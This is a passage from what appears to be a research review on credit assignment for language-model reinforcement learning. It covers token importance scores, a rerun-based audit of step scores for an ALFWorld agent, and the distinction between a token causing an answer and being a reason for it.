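| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 0.125 |

The gain for Qwen2.5-3B would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. The gain for Qwen3-1.7B was also significant when averaged over all of training. For Qwen2.5-3B, inverted scores did only 0.3 points worse than even credit, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

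These results show that the scores contain information that helps training. They are only indirect evidence about causation, because scores that tracked a feature that often occurs alongside the causal tokens could help just as much. For example, the highest-scoring spans contained many calculations, so giving extra credit to every calculation might work equally well without any masking.

Methods without ablation produce similar gains. Li and colleagues include one, KTAE, which weights tokens by how strongly they are associated with correct answers. It averaged 59.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, just below the 59.5 for masking scores. In *TIDE*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36% on a competition benchmark with equal credit for every token, 36% with random weights, and 43% with the combined distance and entropy weights.

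The result also depends on how training uses the scores. Li and colleagues gave extra credit to tokens whose gradient scores were above a threshold, and they varied that threshold. Accuracy on MATH500 was 78.1% with a low threshold and 74.2% with a high one, compared with 75.8% when all tokens got equal credit. When they increased credit but never reduced it, training became unstable and accuracy ended at 61.3%. If we judged the scores by accuracy alone, we would call them helpful or harmful depending on the threshold.

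*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest warning that high-scoring tokens may not be the ones that matter. The study measured how much each token's probability changed when the prompt described the solution as brilliant and correct, or as terrible and wrong. The most sensitive tokens were often words such as "But" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of numbers and operators usually changed little. Reducing the sensitive tokens' credit by up to 20% before rescaling worked better than giving every token equal credit in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. But in a separate comparison, increasing their credit by up to 20% also beat equal credit, though by less.

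Training improved when these tokens received more credit and also when they received less, so better training doesn't prove that a token matters. Stronger changes in either direction did worse, and reducing the credit by 50% or more made training collapse.

A failure to improve training doesn't prove the scores wrong either. Khandoga and colleagues found no benefit on programming problems, where the best checkpoint reached 53.7% with span scores and 54.2% with even credit. Their software detects arithmetic but not loops or conditions, so it may have missed the parts of the code that mattered. They also suggest that a program's correctness depends on many parts at once.

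Finally, influence on an answer is different from influence on its correctness. The mean reported drop was 221 for spans in correct solutions and 235 for spans in incorrect ones. Masking scores show which spans supported the answer the model gave, and the reward then determines whether those spans get credit or blame in training.

### Checking step scores against reruns

Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) used reruns from restored states to audit scores for whole steps of an agent's run. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator.

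The audit covered four steps from each of 43 runs, 172 steps in total. At each step, Zhang restored the history, executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the agent continue. The reference score for the step was the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang ran two independent sets of reruns, each with 16 continuations per action, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

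Before comparing other scores with the reference, Zhang checked whether the reference was consistent across two sets of continuations. The table compares the full second set with increasing numbers of continuations from the first. Ordinary correlation uses the sizes of the effects, while rank correlation uses only their order.

| Continuations per action in the first set | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
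|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

A likely reason for the gap is that a few steps had large effects and most had effects near zero. The effect was clearly different from zero for only 3 of the 172 steps. Two sets of reruns can agree on the large effects while ordering the rest almost at random. The order was more consistent within a single run, where 103 of the 150 pairs without a tie had the same order in both sets, but another 108 pairs had a tie in at least one set. If the same pattern holds for tokens, a list of the few highest-scoring tokens can be reliable even if the ranking below them means very little.

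Zhang then tested two kinds of step score against an earlier set of reruns with three continuations per action. For the first, a 72-billion-parameter judge model rated each step −1, 0 or 1. The second, called implicit credit, was based on the probability the model assigned to an action when given the run's outcome. The judge's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with those reruns (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.168), which is weak but statistically significant. The correlation for implicit credit was 0.019, which could be due to chance.

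Zhang also subtracted the correlation for a shuffled copy of each set of scores. The judge's median advantage over its shuffled copy was 0.026, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266. Because the interval includes zero, the comparison didn't establish an advantage. Noise in the reference makes both kinds of score look worse than they are, and the audit can't rule out a useful signal.

In one part of the audit, Zhang tried to rescue 30 failed runs, using a score to choose which of four steps to change. Zhang then picked the alternative action that had succeeded most often in the first set of reruns and measured its success rate in the second set, so that lucky results wouldn't inflate the estimate.

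Changing the action at the step with the lowest implicit credit raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action there (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). Much of this gain may come from trying several alternatives and keeping the best, rather than from the score finding the step where the run went wrong. Zhang also chose steps at random and searched for the best alternative in the same way, and the steps chosen by score did only 3.33 points better than the random ones (interval −2.1 to 13.3).

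The same comparison would strengthen tests on tokens. If replacing a high-scoring token corrects a wrong solution, we still need to know how often replacing a random token would do so with the same number of attempts.

The audit covers one model and one simulator, and 30 failures are too few to show whether the scores improved the choice of step. Zhang also trained two versions of a smaller model for six updates, one with information about how each run ended and one without. The version with that information solved two more of 128 test tasks than the other after three updates and two fewer after six. Only 7 of its 96 groups of practice runs contained different rewards to learn from, so this result doesn't show that the information is useless.

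### A cause need not be a reason

A token can have a perfectly measured effect on a model's answer and still be irrelevant to the question. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* contains an extreme example, from a set of template-generated yes-or-no questions about probabilities. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. The word was part of a variable's name, which doesn't affect the calculation.

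A second question had nearly the same wording apart from the variable names, but the model answered it correctly only 8% of the time. Deleting any one of many tokens raised its accuracy to almost 100%.

Removing information that should have mattered often had little effect. Without the background conditions and the description of how the variables cause one another, the overall accuracy of five leading models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although a formal solution needs both. When the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

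According to the paper, this happened because the models had learned superficial patterns in the generated questions, probably from seeing similar ones in training. A simple classifier reached 87% accuracy using features such as a question's length and whether its first probability was larger than its second.

"Hard" was a cause of the correct answer by the definition used for importance scores. Its effect was near the maximum and repeated over 100 runs, so more sampling wouldn't change that conclusion. But "hard" wasn't a reason for the answer, because being hard-working doesn't support a yes or a no. "Hard" was a prompt token, but generated tokens can have the same kind of influence, and the punctuation marks that shifted outcomes in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments are probably examples.

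We can test whether a token acts as a reason by making edits that separate its content from its wording. The table shows the results we would expect in the pens example if the model used the second "12" as the price and didn't correct the edited text.

| Edit | Expected answer if the model uses the price |
|---|---|
| Change "12" to "twelve" | 17 |
| Change "12" to "13" | 18 |
| Add "See page 12." and change it to "See page 13." | 17 in both cases |

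If substituting "twelve" changed the answer, the answer would depend on the token's form. The change to "13" applies Zhu and colleagues' standard that the new content should lead to a specific new answer. For the other question, we could replace "hard-working" with "punctual" wherever it appears, which should leave the answer unchanged.

A token can be a reason for the model's answer in this sense and still be a bad reason. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 14" and answers 19 because of it, a high score for "14" correctly identifies the token that caused the mistake.
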